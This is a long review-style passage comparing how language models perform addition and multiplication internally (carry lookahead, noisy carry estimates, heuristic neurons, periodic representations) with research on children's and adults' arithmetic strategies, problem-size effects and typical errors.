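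Klein, Willmes and colleagues (2010), in *Categorical and continuous*, asked whether the difficulty of carrying comes in one step, when the units reach 10, or rises steadily with their sum. They analysed the responses of 16 men who chose between two answers to each of 96 additions in a brain scanner, and who were wrong about 8% of the time. Each extra point in the units sum added about 44 milliseconds to the response time, and each extra point in the tens sum added about 120. By these figures, 27+48, whose units make 15, should take about 260 milliseconds longer than 21+48, whose units make 9. Including the need for a carry as a separate factor did not significantly improve the prediction.

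This is weak evidence against a step, because the sum of the units and the need for a carry correlated at 0.86 in these problems, so a regression can hardly separate them. Larger digits may also be slower to add whether or not they produce a carry. In the brain scans, the need for a carry was associated with activity in left-hemisphere language areas and the basal ganglia, while the sum of the units was associated with activity in the intraparietal sulcus, which Dehaene links to magnitude. Klein and colleagues concluded that the carry effect has both a stepwise and a continuous part, but they used a lenient statistical threshold for the scans and did not correct for the many brain locations they tested.

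### Small networks that carry across every column

A transformer can learn to handle long carries if addition is its only task. An earlier one-layer network, described by Philip Quirke and Fazl Barez, got about 99% of five-digit sums right but failed on sums such as 77778+22222, where the carry runs through the whole number. Only a few in every 100,000 random five-digit sums have a carry that long, so a network can fail on all of them and still get nearly every random sum right.

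Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, solved this with two layers and extra training on the rare cases. For each column, the network works out which of three cases applies:

- The digits make 10 or more, so the column definitely produces a carry.
- The digits make 8 or less, so it definitely does not.
- The digits make exactly 9, so it produces a carry only if it receives one.

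In 147+255, the units sum to 12 and produce a carry. The tens sum to 9, so they pass on a carry only if they receive one. The network combines these to work out the carry into the hundreds before it writes the first digit.

Quirke and colleagues tested this explanation by ablating each part of the network and recording which answer digits became less accurate. In some parts, the activity also fell into three clusters that matched the three cases. They trained seven such networks on numbers with 5, 6 or 10 digits. All seven used the same method and reached 99.9999% accuracy, or at most one error in a million sums. The researchers call the networks verified because they understand the circuits and have tested the rare cases they identified, but this is not a mathematical proof. The results show that a transformer can carry correctly even when it writes the leftmost digit first.

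### One column ahead

General-purpose models seem to use a simpler method. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) probed the internal states of Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which write numbers one digit at a time, at the point where the models had to produce the hundreds digit of a three-digit sum. The probes recovered the hundreds digit well and the tens digit less well. Their accuracy on the units digit stayed below 24%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

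When adding two numbers, looking one column ahead is usually enough to predict a carry, because only a column total of 9 makes the carry depend on the column after it. Baeumel and colleagues tested models on five sets of 100 problems. Mistral and Gemma did well on sums such as 252+163 = 415, where the tens digits alone produce a carry. They often got the hundreds digit wrong when the tens digits totaled 9, whether the ones produced a carry (246+155 = 401) or not (256+142 = 398).

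Llama 3 8B writes three digits per token, but it had the same problem at the boundary between tokens. With six-digit numbers, it did well when the hundreds digits produced a carry by themselves, as in 111,721+111,435. It often got the thousands digit wrong when the hundreds digits added up to 9 and the carry came from the tens, as in 111,382+111,634.

Adding more numbers makes more totals ambiguous, because the carry can be larger than 1. With four numbers it can be as large as 3, so any total that ends in 7, 8 or 9 leaves the next digit open. In 186+261+198+256, the tens digits make 28. The units add a carry of 2, which brings the total to 30, so the hundreds receive 3 instead of 2. If the digits are random, the share of ambiguous columns for k numbers (up to ten) is

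(k − 1) / 10

or 10% for two numbers and 30% for four.

Baeumel and colleagues assumed that a model picks one of the two possible carries at random in these cases. They predicted that it would get the first digit of the sum right 97.4% of the time when adding two numbers and 87.8% when adding four. Without an example in the prompt, Gemma scored 97.1% and Mistral 94.6% with two numbers. As the researchers added more numbers, both models' accuracy fell roughly as predicted, although it was somewhat lower than predicted with eight or more.

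The match is looser than it looks because the researchers counted every possible total of the tens digits as equally likely, but random digits produce middling totals more often. Allowing for this lowers the predictions to about 95% and 85%. A random choice is also a poor guess in some cases. For example, if four tens digits add up to 27, the carry into the hundreds is 3 only if the units add up to at least 30, which happens about 2% of the time. The five sets of problems are better evidence for the one-column lookahead because they don't depend on these assumptions.

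### The carry as a noisy quantity

In Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), *The Shape of Addition*, the carry is a continuous quantity that a model estimates with some error. The researchers call this quantity the carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

The correct carry into a column is Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + …, rounded down, where r₁ is the total of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the total two columns to the right, and so on. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, Φ is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so the carry is 1. If the model's estimate of Φ is slightly too low, say 0.99, it rounds down to 0 and the model writes 3 instead of 4.

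Wen and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Errors were frequent when Φ was close to a whole number and rare when it was halfway between two. Bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 accounted for about 80% of the variation in the error rate. The standard deviation rose to 0.12 for sums of four numbers and 0.25 for sums of five. The researchers classified the errors at only one answer position, where 93% of the wrong digits were off by exactly one. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B also made more errors when Φ was near a whole number.

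The model always gave the same answer to the same problem, so the noise represents estimation errors that vary between problems.

The noisy carry and the one-column lookahead mostly predict trouble on the same sums:

| Sum | Carries | Total of the tens digits | Φ for the hundreds | One-column lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147+293 = 440 | 2 | 13 | 1.40 | Sure |
| 147+255 = 402 | 2 | 9 | 1.02 | Unsure |
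| 256+142 = 398 | 0 | 9 | 0.98 | Unsure |
| 149+249 = 398 | 1 | 8 | 0.98 | Sure |

The two accounts differ on 149+249. Its tens digits total 8, and a carry from the ones can raise that only to 9, so a model that looks one column ahead should have no difficulty. On the noisy account, a model should be as likely to get this sum wrong as 256+142, so sums like this one could distinguish the two accounts.

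Results from Wen and colleagues suggest that the carry is the weak part of the calculation in Qwen3-4B. They used probes to read the column total and the carry from the model's final layer, then combined them into a digit. The digit was right 96.0% of the time when they used the decoded total with the true carry, but only 90.5% when they used the true total with the decoded carry. They also pushed the model's state toward a higher carry, which changed its answer from 4 to 5. States near a boundary needed a smaller push. But the state in the last layer almost directly determines the output, so this experiment shows little about how the model works out the carry.

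### Sums of up to 100 digits

Larger models make similar errors on longer numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 10,000 sums of two numbers, 100 for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, except when Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code. Even then, it sometimes failed to use the code or copied the result incorrectly.

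Bie and colleagues attributed most errors to two causes. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. For 555555+123456 = 679011, shifting 123456 one place to the right gives an answer that begins 567900. In a close carry error, the first wrong digit is off by one because the model carried when the column to its right added up to 9, or failed to carry when that column added up to 10. These totals include any carry the column receives, so writing 302 for 147+255 and writing 498 for 149+249 are both close carry errors. Counts of these errors therefore don't help to decide between the lookahead and the noisy carry.

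Misalignments and close carries together made up 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. Misalignment seems to depend partly on tokenization. GPT-5, which splits numbers into groups of three digits, was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

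The close carry errors looked largely independent of one another. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, its chance of getting through n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A model with an error rate of 2% per close carry, for example, would get 15 close carries right 74% of the time (0.98^15). About one column in five is a close carry, so a 75-digit sum typically has about 15. This formula fitted Gemma 3 27B best, while several other models made fewer errors at the last close carry than it predicts.

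Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which Bie and colleagues did not test, so the error rates may be out of date.

### Different sums are hard for people and models

People and models can both lose a carry and answer 302 for 147+255, but different sums are difficult for them. A person who works from the right should find 147+293 and 147+255 about equally hard, since both need two carries, but only 147+255 should be risky for Mistral and Gemma. The sum 256+142 is easy for a person because it has no carries, but both models often get sums of its type wrong.

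The men in the scanner took longer as the sum of the units grew, so a total of 17 was harder than a total of 10. But Qwen3-4B makes the most errors when the total is just large enough to need a carry or just too small, and relatively few at a total of 17.

People and models can also make different errors. A person who forgets the carry from the units in 147+255 writes 392, while a model that misjudges only the hundreds digit can write 302. Adding 256+142 involves no carry, so forgetting one can't produce 498, but a model that wrongly anticipates a carry into the hundreds could give that answer.

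### Writing the carry down

A person working on paper can write down the carry, and a model can do something similar by writing out its steps. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied this by comparing three released versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from successive stages of training. One was fine-tuned on example answers, the next was also trained on preferences between answers, and the final version also went through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

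On problems that each version completed both with and without writing out its steps, only the final version was significantly more accurate with them, by 6.2 percentage points. Dalton then gave each version the reasoning written by the others. All three versions were more accurate with the final version's reasoning, so its advantage seems to come mostly from the reasoning it writes.

Probes could read the carries from the internal states of the first and final versions about equally well, but changing the carry inside the model was much harder. Dalton paired problems that differed in whether a column received a carry, and swapped parts of the internal state between them. If those parts held the carry, only one digit of the answer should have changed. That happened in at most 12.5% of 64 test pairs with one method, and never with activation patching. The model may spread the carry over many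 places, or the interventions may have missed the right one.

Dalton also stopped the model from attending to parts of its written reasoning. Hiding the step that used a carry disrupted the answer no more than hiding a random step, perhaps because the step before still contained the carry. Hiding both steps disrupted the final version more than hiding two random steps. It also changed other digits and affected whether the model finished its answer, so the missing carry doesn't explain the whole effect.

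## Many strategies at once: children's arithmetic and the bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues argue that when a language model answers a short arithmetic problem in one pass, it adds up the effects of many simple rules, each of which favours some answers. They call this a bag of heuristics. In their account, the model neither looks up the answer in a memorized table nor follows a procedure such as adding with carrying, which gets every sum right when followed correctly. Children also have several ways of doing the same sum, but they use them one at a time.

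### Sorting neurons into rules

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and gave none of them extra training in arithmetic. The problems were bare expressions such as "226-68=", with operands from 0 to 300. Llama 3 8B solved 97% of the additions, 96% of the subtractions, 92% of the divisions and 84% of the multiplications. GPT-J solved only 23% of the additions and 9% of the subtractions. (It got 80.5% of sums right for Kantamneni and Tegmark, who stopped at 99 and added instructions to the prompt.)

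The circuit that accounts for 96% of Llama 3 8B's performance needs only 3,200 neurons for each operation, about 200 in each of 16 middle and late layers. Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activity of these neurons against the two operands and found five kinds of rule:

- **Range:** an operand or the result lies in a certain interval, such as 150 to 180.
- **Remainder:** an operand or the result leaves a certain remainder, for example because it is even.
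- **Digit pattern:** a number has certain digits in certain places, such as a 1 in the hundreds and a 2 in the units.
- **Equal operands:** both numbers are the same, which in a subtraction makes the answer 0.
- **Several results:** the neuron favours two to four unrelated answers. This kind occurred only in division.

To match neurons to rules, they compared two lists of equal length: the problems that fit the rule and the problems on which the neuron was most active. For rules about the result, they also took into account how much the neuron raised the logit of the right answer. A neuron counted as following the rule if the lists overlapped by at least 60%. By this test, 91% of the neurons followed at least one rule.

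The test is lenient for broad rules, though strict for narrow ones. Half of all problems have an even first operand, so a neuron that ignored parity would still overlap with that rule by about 50%. The 91% figure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, especially since each neuron was tested against many rules.

### How 226−68 becomes 158

In Llama 3 8B, neurons in the first layer respond to simple properties of each number. One is active for numbers above 100, such as 226, and another for numbers ending in 8, such as 68. Attention heads then copy information about both numbers to the final position, where the rule neurons use it.

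Some neurons respond to a property of one operand, such as 226 being even. These often pass information to later layers without directly favouring the right answer. Other neurons respond to the result and raise the logits of particular answers. One of these, in layer 24, favours results between 150 and 180. It has to combine the sizes of both operands, so its rule already includes a rough subtraction.

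That neuron can't tell 158 from 157 or 168, so the model needs other rules. Suppose that four neurons of the kinds listed above each add one point to every answer that fits their rule:

| Rule for the result | 158 | 157 | 168 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Even | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remainder of 3 after division by 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
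| Total | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The right answer scores highest even though no single rule identifies it. Its lead is small, and if the neuron for the tens digit failed to respond, 158 would tie with 168. In the real model, hundreds of neurons contribute by different amounts.

### Switching the rules off

Nikankin and colleagues used ablation to test whether the rules matter. For each rule, they took 100 solved problems that fit it and 100 that did not, and switched off the neurons that followed it. Accuracy on the problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and it fell less on the others. They say it didn't fall further because some neurons miss some of the problems their rule should cover, and because the remaining rules still favour the right answer.

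The researchers then chose which neurons to switch off separately for each problem. For 226−68, they would find the rules that fit the operands and the answer, 158, and switch off the neurons that best matched those rules. In all four models, this reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that did not fit the problem.

The second experiment is good evidence that the model needs these neurons, but weaker evidence that they work as independent rules. The researchers used the right answer to choose the neurons, so they removed many of the neurons that raise that answer's logit. Any model in which many neurons produce the answer together would lose accuracy in this test, whether or not the neurons followed a common algorithm.

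To find out why Llama 3 8B gets some problems wrong, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems it solved with 50 it failed. On average, the failed problems had more neurons whose rules fit them, so the model did not fail for lack of rules. But together those neurons added slightly less to the logit of the right answer, either because some did not respond when they should have or because they favoured the right answer too little. This explanation is incomplete, because the researchers measured support for the right answer but not for the wrong answer the model gave.

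### Rules as parts of a rotation

Evidence from the neurons suggests that Kantamneni and Tegmark's Clock account overlaps with the bag of heuristics, although the two seem contradictory. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) contrasts the two studies, describing the first as crediting models with an algorithm and the second as crediting them with pattern matching. It tries to connect them by tracing addition through the layers of Llama 3 8B.

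Kantamneni and Tegmark found that about 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to solve 80% of their sums when they fixed all the others at their average activity. They described the input to each of these neurons as a straight-line part plus waves of the form

c · cos( 2π(t − d) / T )

where t is a, b or a+b, the period T is 2, 5, 10 or 100, c is the height of the wave and d is the number at which it peaks. Replacing the neurons' real inputs with these formulas kept about 75% of the performance. If t is a+b, T is 10 and d is 8, the wave is highest for sums that end in 8. A neuron that is active only near the top of this wave follows the rule "the result ends in 8", so it fits both accounts.

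Range rules separate the accounts better. A wave of period 100 that peaks at 165 also peaks at 65 and 265, so a neuron that responds only to this wave can't be limited to results between 150 and 180. Nikankin and colleagues' examples from Llama 3 8B include both periodic and range-limited neurons. One addition neuron in the last layer favours 164, 163, 464, 363 and 63, which nearly repeat every hundred. Another in the same layer favours the ten numbers from 250 to 259, with no such repeat. It may draw on the linear part of the helix, which would still fit the Clock account. A subtraction neuron that favours multiples of 8 is harder to reconcile with that account, because none of the Clock's periods picks out multiples of 8.

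The best evidence that rule neurons can be parts of a larger scheme comes from the 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. Individually, the neurons look like rules. For example, one responds when exactly one operand is even, and another when both are. But the neurons of each period jointly point to the sum on that period's circle, which would be unlikely if the rules were unrelated.

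For addition in this model, the rules in layer 18 look like parts of a periodic method. That method may not be a true rotation, since the Pizza algorithm could produce similar outputs. The 28 neurons are also all in one layer, while Nikankin and colleagues found rules in 16. Perhaps the middle layers compute the sum on circles and many of the later rules turn it into a particular answer, as Kantamneni and Tegmark propose for GPT-J. The bag of heuristics also covers multiplication and division, for which there is much less evidence of a periodic method.

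A researcher could test this by switching off a single neuron with period 10. If the neurons with that period work together, the position on the circle should shift by an angle that can be predicted from the missing neuron's output, and the last digit of the wrong answers should shift to match. If the rules are independent, the model should do worse only on problems that fit the missing rule, and its errors on them should not depend on the other neurons with that period.

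### One child, several methods

Psychologists also once thought that young children add by a single method, counting on from the larger number. To add 3 and 6, a child would count "6, 7, 8, 9". If children always do this, the time they take should rise steadily with the smaller number. According to the American psychologist Robert Siegler, researchers confirmed this prediction in Europe and North America, and in ordinary and special schools.

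Siegler nevertheless concluded that the theory was wrong. For his 1987 paper, *The perils of averaging data over strategies*, he timed young children on simple additions and asked them how they had solved each one. When he averaged all the trials, he got the usual result. But the children reported counting on from the larger number in little more than a third of the trials. In the others, they said they had remembered the answer, counted from 1, guessed, or split a number to make the sum easier, as in 7+6 = 7+3+3. The smaller number predicted their times well when they reported counting on, but poorly otherwise.

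Individual children also switch strategies when they see a problem again. When Siegler and Jeff Shrager gave four- and five-year-olds the same problems on two days, the children changed their method about a third of the time, and not always to a more advanced one. Siegler later described development as overlapping waves, in which each strategy becomes more common and then less common as children get older, and a child of any age uses several. Counting everything from 1 usually comes first, followed by counting on. Older children mostly remember small sums and split larger ones, but even adults sometimes count.

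Children tend to choose strategies sensibly. A figure in a Macmillan textbook, based on Siegler's 1986 data, shows that the more often children get a problem wrong, the more often they use a visible strategy on it, such as counting on their fingers. Four- and five-year-olds usually remembered the answer to 2+2 but used a visible strategy for 4+3. Macmillan's *Acquisition of Academic Skills* reports the same pattern in reading, where first graders recognize "in" at once but often sound out "parade".

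### How a child chooses without deciding

Siegler and Shrager's strategy-choice model (1984) explains these choices without assuming that a child knows which strategy is best. In the model, each problem is linked to several possible answers, some more strongly than others. The child first tries to remember the answer, and a more strongly linked answer is more likely to come to mind. If the link is stronger than a confidence threshold, the child says the answer. If not, the child may try again, and if no answer passes the threshold, falls back on another strategy, such as counting. The threshold varies from trial to trial, so a child can remember an answer one day and count the next.

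In a simplified version, the strengths sᵢ for a problem add up to 1, the child tries to remember only once, and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Answer i then comes to mind with probability sᵢ and passes the threshold with probability sᵢ, so

chance of answering from memory = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

If 2+2 is linked to 4 with a strength of 0.8, and to 3 and 5 with 0.1 each, the child answers from memory 66% of the time and is nearly always right when doing so. If 4+3 is linked to 7 with a strength of 0.3, to 5 and 8 with 0.25 each, and to 6 with 0.2, the child answers from memory only about 26% of the time and is right about a third of those times. In the other trials, the child counts.

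Each answer the child gives, right or wrong, strengthens the link between that answer and the problem. Counting usually produces 7 for 4+3, so the link between them grows until the child no longer needs to count.

### Rules that vote and strategies that compete

The individual rules in a language model are poor counterparts to a child's strategies. Counting on from 6 is enough for a child to solve 3+6, but a model has to combine a rule such as "the result is even" with others to get an answer. The child also uses one strategy at a time and can try another if it fails, whereas all the model's rules contribute to the same answer in a single pass.

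The links between problems and answers in Siegler and Shrager's model are a closer match to Llama's heuristics. In both, several possible answers have different strengths, and the strongest is usually chosen. *A Small Math Model* (Rahman and Shrager, 2025) likens a child's links to the probabilities in a language model. But in the 1984 model a child builds up the links separately for each problem, whereas Llama's rules apply to many problems, so it can solve 226−68 even if that problem was not in its training data.

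A model that answers in one pass also has no confidence threshold, so it can't switch to counting when its rules only weakly favor the right answer. It might, however, process easy and hard problems differently. In GPT-NeoX-20B, Baeumel and colleagues found that the right answer to sums of up to 99 appeared as early as layer 26 and ranked first by about layers 32 to 34, earlier than for larger sums. They suggest that the model may use different mechanisms for easy and hard sums, which would resemble a child who remembers 2+2 but counts for 4+3. But one set of rules for all sums could also produce this pattern if it favored the right answer more strongly for small sums.

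Siegler's warning about averages applies here too. Nikankin and colleagues ranked neurons by their average effect over many problems, and Kantamneni and Tegmark averaged over pairs of prompts. If a model solved some sums with one set of neurons and other sums with a different set, averaging could make the two sets look like one circuit. Kantamneni and Tegmark say the Clock could be one of several methods in use.

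Language models have something like a backup strategy when they can write out their steps. To find out whether a model chooses this strategy when needed, researchers could borrow the choice/no-choice method from psychology. Participants solve each problem as they like in the choice condition, then must use one given strategy for every problem in each no-choice condition, which shows how well that strategy works on both easy and hard problems. Torbeyns, Peters and colleagues used this method with 63 children aged 11 to 12 in *Subtraction by Addition Strategy Use in Children of Varying Mathematical Achievement Level*.

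A model would have to answer at once in one no-choice condition and write out every step in the other. In the choice condition, it could do either. If it resembled the children, it would write out its steps mainly on the problems it got wrong when it had to answer at once. A better test would also weaken the model's internal support for particular answers and see whether it then wrote out its steps more often. This would show whether its choice depends on the strength of its immediate answer, as Siegler and Shrager propose for children.

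### Two kinds of learning curve

Nikankin and colleagues tracked how the rules developed in Pythia-6.9B, using versions its developers had published from different stages of training. They examined the model every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000, the earliest version that was good at arithmetic, to step 143,000. Neurons gradually took on the rules they had at the end of training. On average, the neurons that already followed their final rules accounted for 79% of what all the rule neurons contributed at each stage. Switching off 25 neurons per layer whose rules fit a problem brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so the researchers found no sign of an earlier method that the rules later replaced.

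*Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gradual change in a small model. Classifiers could identify the correct digit from its internal state more accurately as training went on.

Children's learning curves look different because their use of strategies rises and falls. Rahman and Shrager reproduced this in a small neural network that learned to add numbers from 1 to 5. They gave it two ways to add, recalling the answer and counting on fingers. When its confidence in a recalled answer was too low, it counted and then learned from the result. Finger-counting became more common while accuracy rose quickly, and eventually disappeared as recall became nearly perfect. If addition practice began before the network could count well, the two skills interfered with each other at first.

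This network shows that the theory works when someone builds the strategies and the threshold into a system, but not that a language model develops them by itself. The closest thing to a fading strategy in Pythia is the remaining 21% of the rules' contribution, which came from neurons that did not keep the same rules until the end of training. Those neurons may have exchanged one rule for another of the same kind. Even at the end of training, Pythia got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions correct. A fading method could also have appeared and disappeared before step 23,000.

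Children also learn from their own answers, right or wrong, while Pythia learned from text that people had written. Reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own answers, is closer to how children learn. If a model learned to add by counting in writing and then began to answer the same sums directly, without any reward for shorter answers, its development would look more like a child's.

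Before Rahman and Shrager's network learned 3+4, it tended to answer 3 or 4, repeating one of the operands, or 5, the number that comes next when counting. Researchers could also check whether early versions of Pythia make these mistakes on small sums, and whether switching off neurons that continue a counting sequence stops the model from answering 5.

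## Remembered facts: problem size, practice and typical errors

Children count less as they practise small sums and products, and most adults answer problems such as 3 × 4 mainly from memory. People take much longer over 7 × 8 than over 2 × 3 and get it wrong more often, which psychologists call the problem-size effect. This memory therefore does not work like a printed multiplication table, where both products take equally long to look up. Psychologists have tried to explain the effect by practice, by interference between similar facts and, for very small sums, by fast counting. Language models also learn products from examples, and for some models researchers can count those examples, which is not possible for a person.

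### Small problems, large problems and the exceptions

Zimmerman, Shalom and colleagues (2016), in *Arithmetic on Your Phone*, collected their data with an arithmetic game for Android phones. Within two weeks, 513 people, most of them from Argentina, had solved more than 90,000 problems. For one-digit numbers, the researchers fitted straight lines that relate response times and error rates to the product of the two numbers. For multiplications of two different numbers, the lines are

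time in milliseconds = 2,406 + 35.0 × product

errors in % = 1.56 + 0.211 × product

They fitted separate lines to additions, where they also used the product as the measure of size, and to ties, which are problems with two equal numbers. The lines predict:

| Problem | Time | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 | 2.20 s | 2.0% |
| 6 + 7 | 3.06 s | 4.6% |
| 6 + 6 | 2.13 s | 3.0% |
| 2 × 3 | 2.62 s | 2.8% |
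| 7 × 8 | 4.37 s | 13.4% |
| 7 × 7 | 2.65 s | 5.8% |

These times include typing on a phone, so the differences between problems matter more than the totals. Dallaway's *Memory for Multiplication Facts* reports that adults need about one second for 7 × 8 in the laboratory. Straight lines also simplify the pattern, because the times level off as the products grow.

Ties are the clearest exception to the problem-size effect, since 6 + 6 takes about as long as 2 + 3. Multiplications with a 5 are also an exception, as people solved them 319 milliseconds faster than expected for their size. An explanation of the effect should cover these exceptions.

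### Practice

The simplest explanation for why people answer small problems faster is that they have practised them more. In 1995 Ashcraft and Christy counted the sums and products in elementary school textbooks and found that small ones occurred more often than large ones. If each correct answer strengthens the link between a problem and its answer, as in Siegler and Shrager's model of children's arithmetic, the answer to 2 × 3 should come to mind faster than the answer to 7 × 8.

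Small problems are easier and appear more often in textbooks, but this correlation doesn't establish that practice makes them easier. Textbook writers may use fewer large problems because children find them hard. McCloskey and colleagues also objected in 1991 that there is no reason to think adults keep meeting small problems more often than large ones.

Dallaway tested the practice account with a small neural network that learned the 64 products from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. During training, 2 × 2 counted ten times as much as 9 × 9, with the other problems in between. After training, activity built up in the network's output units, one for each possible product, until one passed a threshold. The number of steps this took represented response time.

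The network's times correlated with those of adults at 0.36, accounting for about 13% of the variation. To imitate adult life, Dallaway then gave the network much more training in which all problems counted equally. The correlation fell to 0.19 and was no longer statistically significant. Networks trained only with equal practice also matched people poorly. Uneven practice in childhood could therefore explain part of the effect, but in this network later practice removed most of it.

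Practice does not explain the exceptions well either. Ties were among the network's slowest problems until Dallaway added an input that marked them. The fives were fast without an added input, although the fours had received more practice. Dallaway suggests this is because the products of 5 occur in no other row of the table, whereas 12, for example, is both 2 × 6 and 3 × 4.

People may also practise a fact as a phrase in a fixed order. Chinese pupils learn the table with the smaller number first, and as adults they answer 4 × 7 faster than 7 × 4. Zimmerman and colleagues' players, who were mostly Spanish speakers, were faster when the larger number came first. Four facts, such as "seis por cuatro es veinticuatro" (6 × 4 = 24), rhyme in Spanish in only one order. Players answered all four faster in the rhyming order, although for one of them the difference passed only a lenient statistical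 test.

This fits the theory that people store products as words, which was proposed by Dehaene, one of the researchers. But in all four rhymes the last digit of the answer repeats the second number, which might itself help. In *Arithmetic in two languages*, bilingual adults judged whether given products were right. On large problems they were slower in the language they had learned to multiply in than in their other language, which is harder to reconcile with the theory.

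### Interference between neighbouring products

Another explanation is that similar facts interfere with each other. For most adults, 8 × 6 brings to mind 48 but perhaps also 56, the answer to 8 × 7. *The neural bases of the multiplication problem-size effect across countries* describes this account as compatible with an explanation based on practice, since a well-practised fact should also be easier to tell apart from similar ones.

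Tom Verguts and Wim Fias proposed a more exact version in 2005, the interacting neighbours model. The neighbours of a problem are the products one step away in the multiplication table. A neighbour supports the right answer if it has the same tens digit or the same units digit, and competes with it otherwise. The model can produce a size effect from the layout of the table alone:

| Problem | Answer | Neighbours | Neighbours with the same tens digit |
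|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 3 | 6 | 3, 4, 8, 9 | 4 |
| 3 × 6 | 18 | 12, 15, 21, 24 | 2 |
| 6 × 7 | 42 | 35, 36, 48, 49 | 2 |
| 7 × 8 | 56 | 48, 49, 63, 64 | 0 |

None of these neighbours shares the answer's units digit. The neighbours of 2 × 3 are 2 or 3 away from the answer, so they tend to stay within the same ten, while those of 7 × 8 are 7 or 8 away and fall outside the fifties.

The table's layout may also explain the exceptions. If the order of the numbers doesn't matter, a tie such as 7 × 7 has only two different neighbours, 42 and 56, so fewer answers compete. In the row for 5, the units digit alternates between 5 and 0, so answers two steps apart end in the same digit.

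One way to test the model is to measure how hard it is for people to reject different wrong answers. In *Sex differences in number processing*, 74 people were slower and made more errors when a wrong answer came from the same row as the right one. A shared tens digit also led to more errors but did not slow people significantly. The study therefore supports interference within rows more strongly than a special role for shared digits. Campbell and colleagues found in 2011 that how close neighbours are in size also matters, apart from any digits they share.

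The interference may spread beyond immediate neighbours. In *Automatic activation of the shared-digit network*, Sapir-Yogev and Ashkenazi (2025) report that their earlier experiment showed that a one-digit multiplication problem automatically activates all the others that share a digit with it.

### Fast counting in very small sums

Some psychologists doubt that adults recall the answers to very small sums from memory. In 2013 Pierre Barrouillet and Catherine Thevenot argued that the size effect in small additions could come from counting so fast that people don't notice it. A person would solve 3 + 2 by moving along a mental number line or a sequence of number words. Their account applies only to adding numbers up to 4, perhaps because people can attend to only about four items at once.

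The argument depends on where the size effect stops. In 2016, Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet timed people on sums that include a 1. From 2 + 1 to 4 + 1, each step added about 28 milliseconds, but 5 + 1 was faster than 4 + 1. For larger numbers the times went up and down, rising by an average of only 7 milliseconds per step. If people remembered all these answers, there would be no obvious reason for a break at 4.

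Yalin Chen and Jamie Campbell replied in 2018 that response times for sums with a 1 rise steadily up to a total of 8. They left out sums to 10, which researchers had long known to be unusually fast, and sums to 9, which might also be faster because they are next to sums to 10. They also argued that interference can explain the size effect in very small sums.

Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory*, replied that the break at 4 disappears only if one leaves these problems out. They added that interference should also produce a size effect for other sums with totals from 7 to 10, but there was none in the 2016 data. The slope was −5 milliseconds per step, or 1 millisecond without the sums to 10. They also argued that if sums to 9 benefited from their neighbours, sums to 11 should too, yet people were much slower on sums to 11. This last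 argument is weak, because sums to 11 cross a ten and many adults calculate them in steps.

Asking people how they solved a sum can't show whether they remembered the answer or counted, because the proposed counting is unconscious. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* uses brain scans instead. As children grew older, the size of very small additions had a stronger effect on activity in the intraparietal sulcus. One might expect a weaker effect if memory were replacing counting. But Dehaene places the magnitude code in the same region, so the effect may come from the sizes of the numbers instead of from counting.

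Even if people do use fast counting, it explains only part of the problem-size effect. Thevenot and Barrouillet limit it to very small sums, so the extra time for 7 × 8 must come from practice, interference or something else.

### Four wrong answers to 7 × 8

People's mistakes are better evidence than their response times about how they store products. Psychologists classify a wrong product by whether it appears in the multiplication table and whether it shares an operand with the problem. An operand-related error is the right answer to another problem with one of the same operands. A table-related error is in the table but in neither operand's row. Dallaway reports the shares that Campbell and Graham found in 1985, when 60 adults under mild time pressure got 7.65% of one-digit products wrong:

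| Answer to 7 × 8 | Right answer to | Type of error | Share of adults' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 or 63 | 6 × 8 or 7 × 9 | Operand-related | 79.1% |
| 54 | 6 × 9 | Table-related | 13.5% |
| 55 | Nothing from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9 | Non-table | 7.4% |

The shares cover all the problems, not just 7 × 8. For comparison, if someone answered 7 × 8 with a random wrong number from 4 to 81, about 61% of the possible answers would not be in the table. Even if they chose a random wrong product from the table, only 14 of the 30 possible answers, or 47%, would be operand-related.

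When adults err, they thus usually recall the product of a similar problem. If they calculated 7 × 8 from scratch and slipped in the final addition, 55 and 57 should be common errors. Zimmerman and colleagues found that 43% of their players' errors were immediate neighbours of the right answer in the multiplication table, far more than were numerically within 2 of it. Their figure is lower than Campbell and Graham's 79.1% partly because it leaves out more distant products in the same row.

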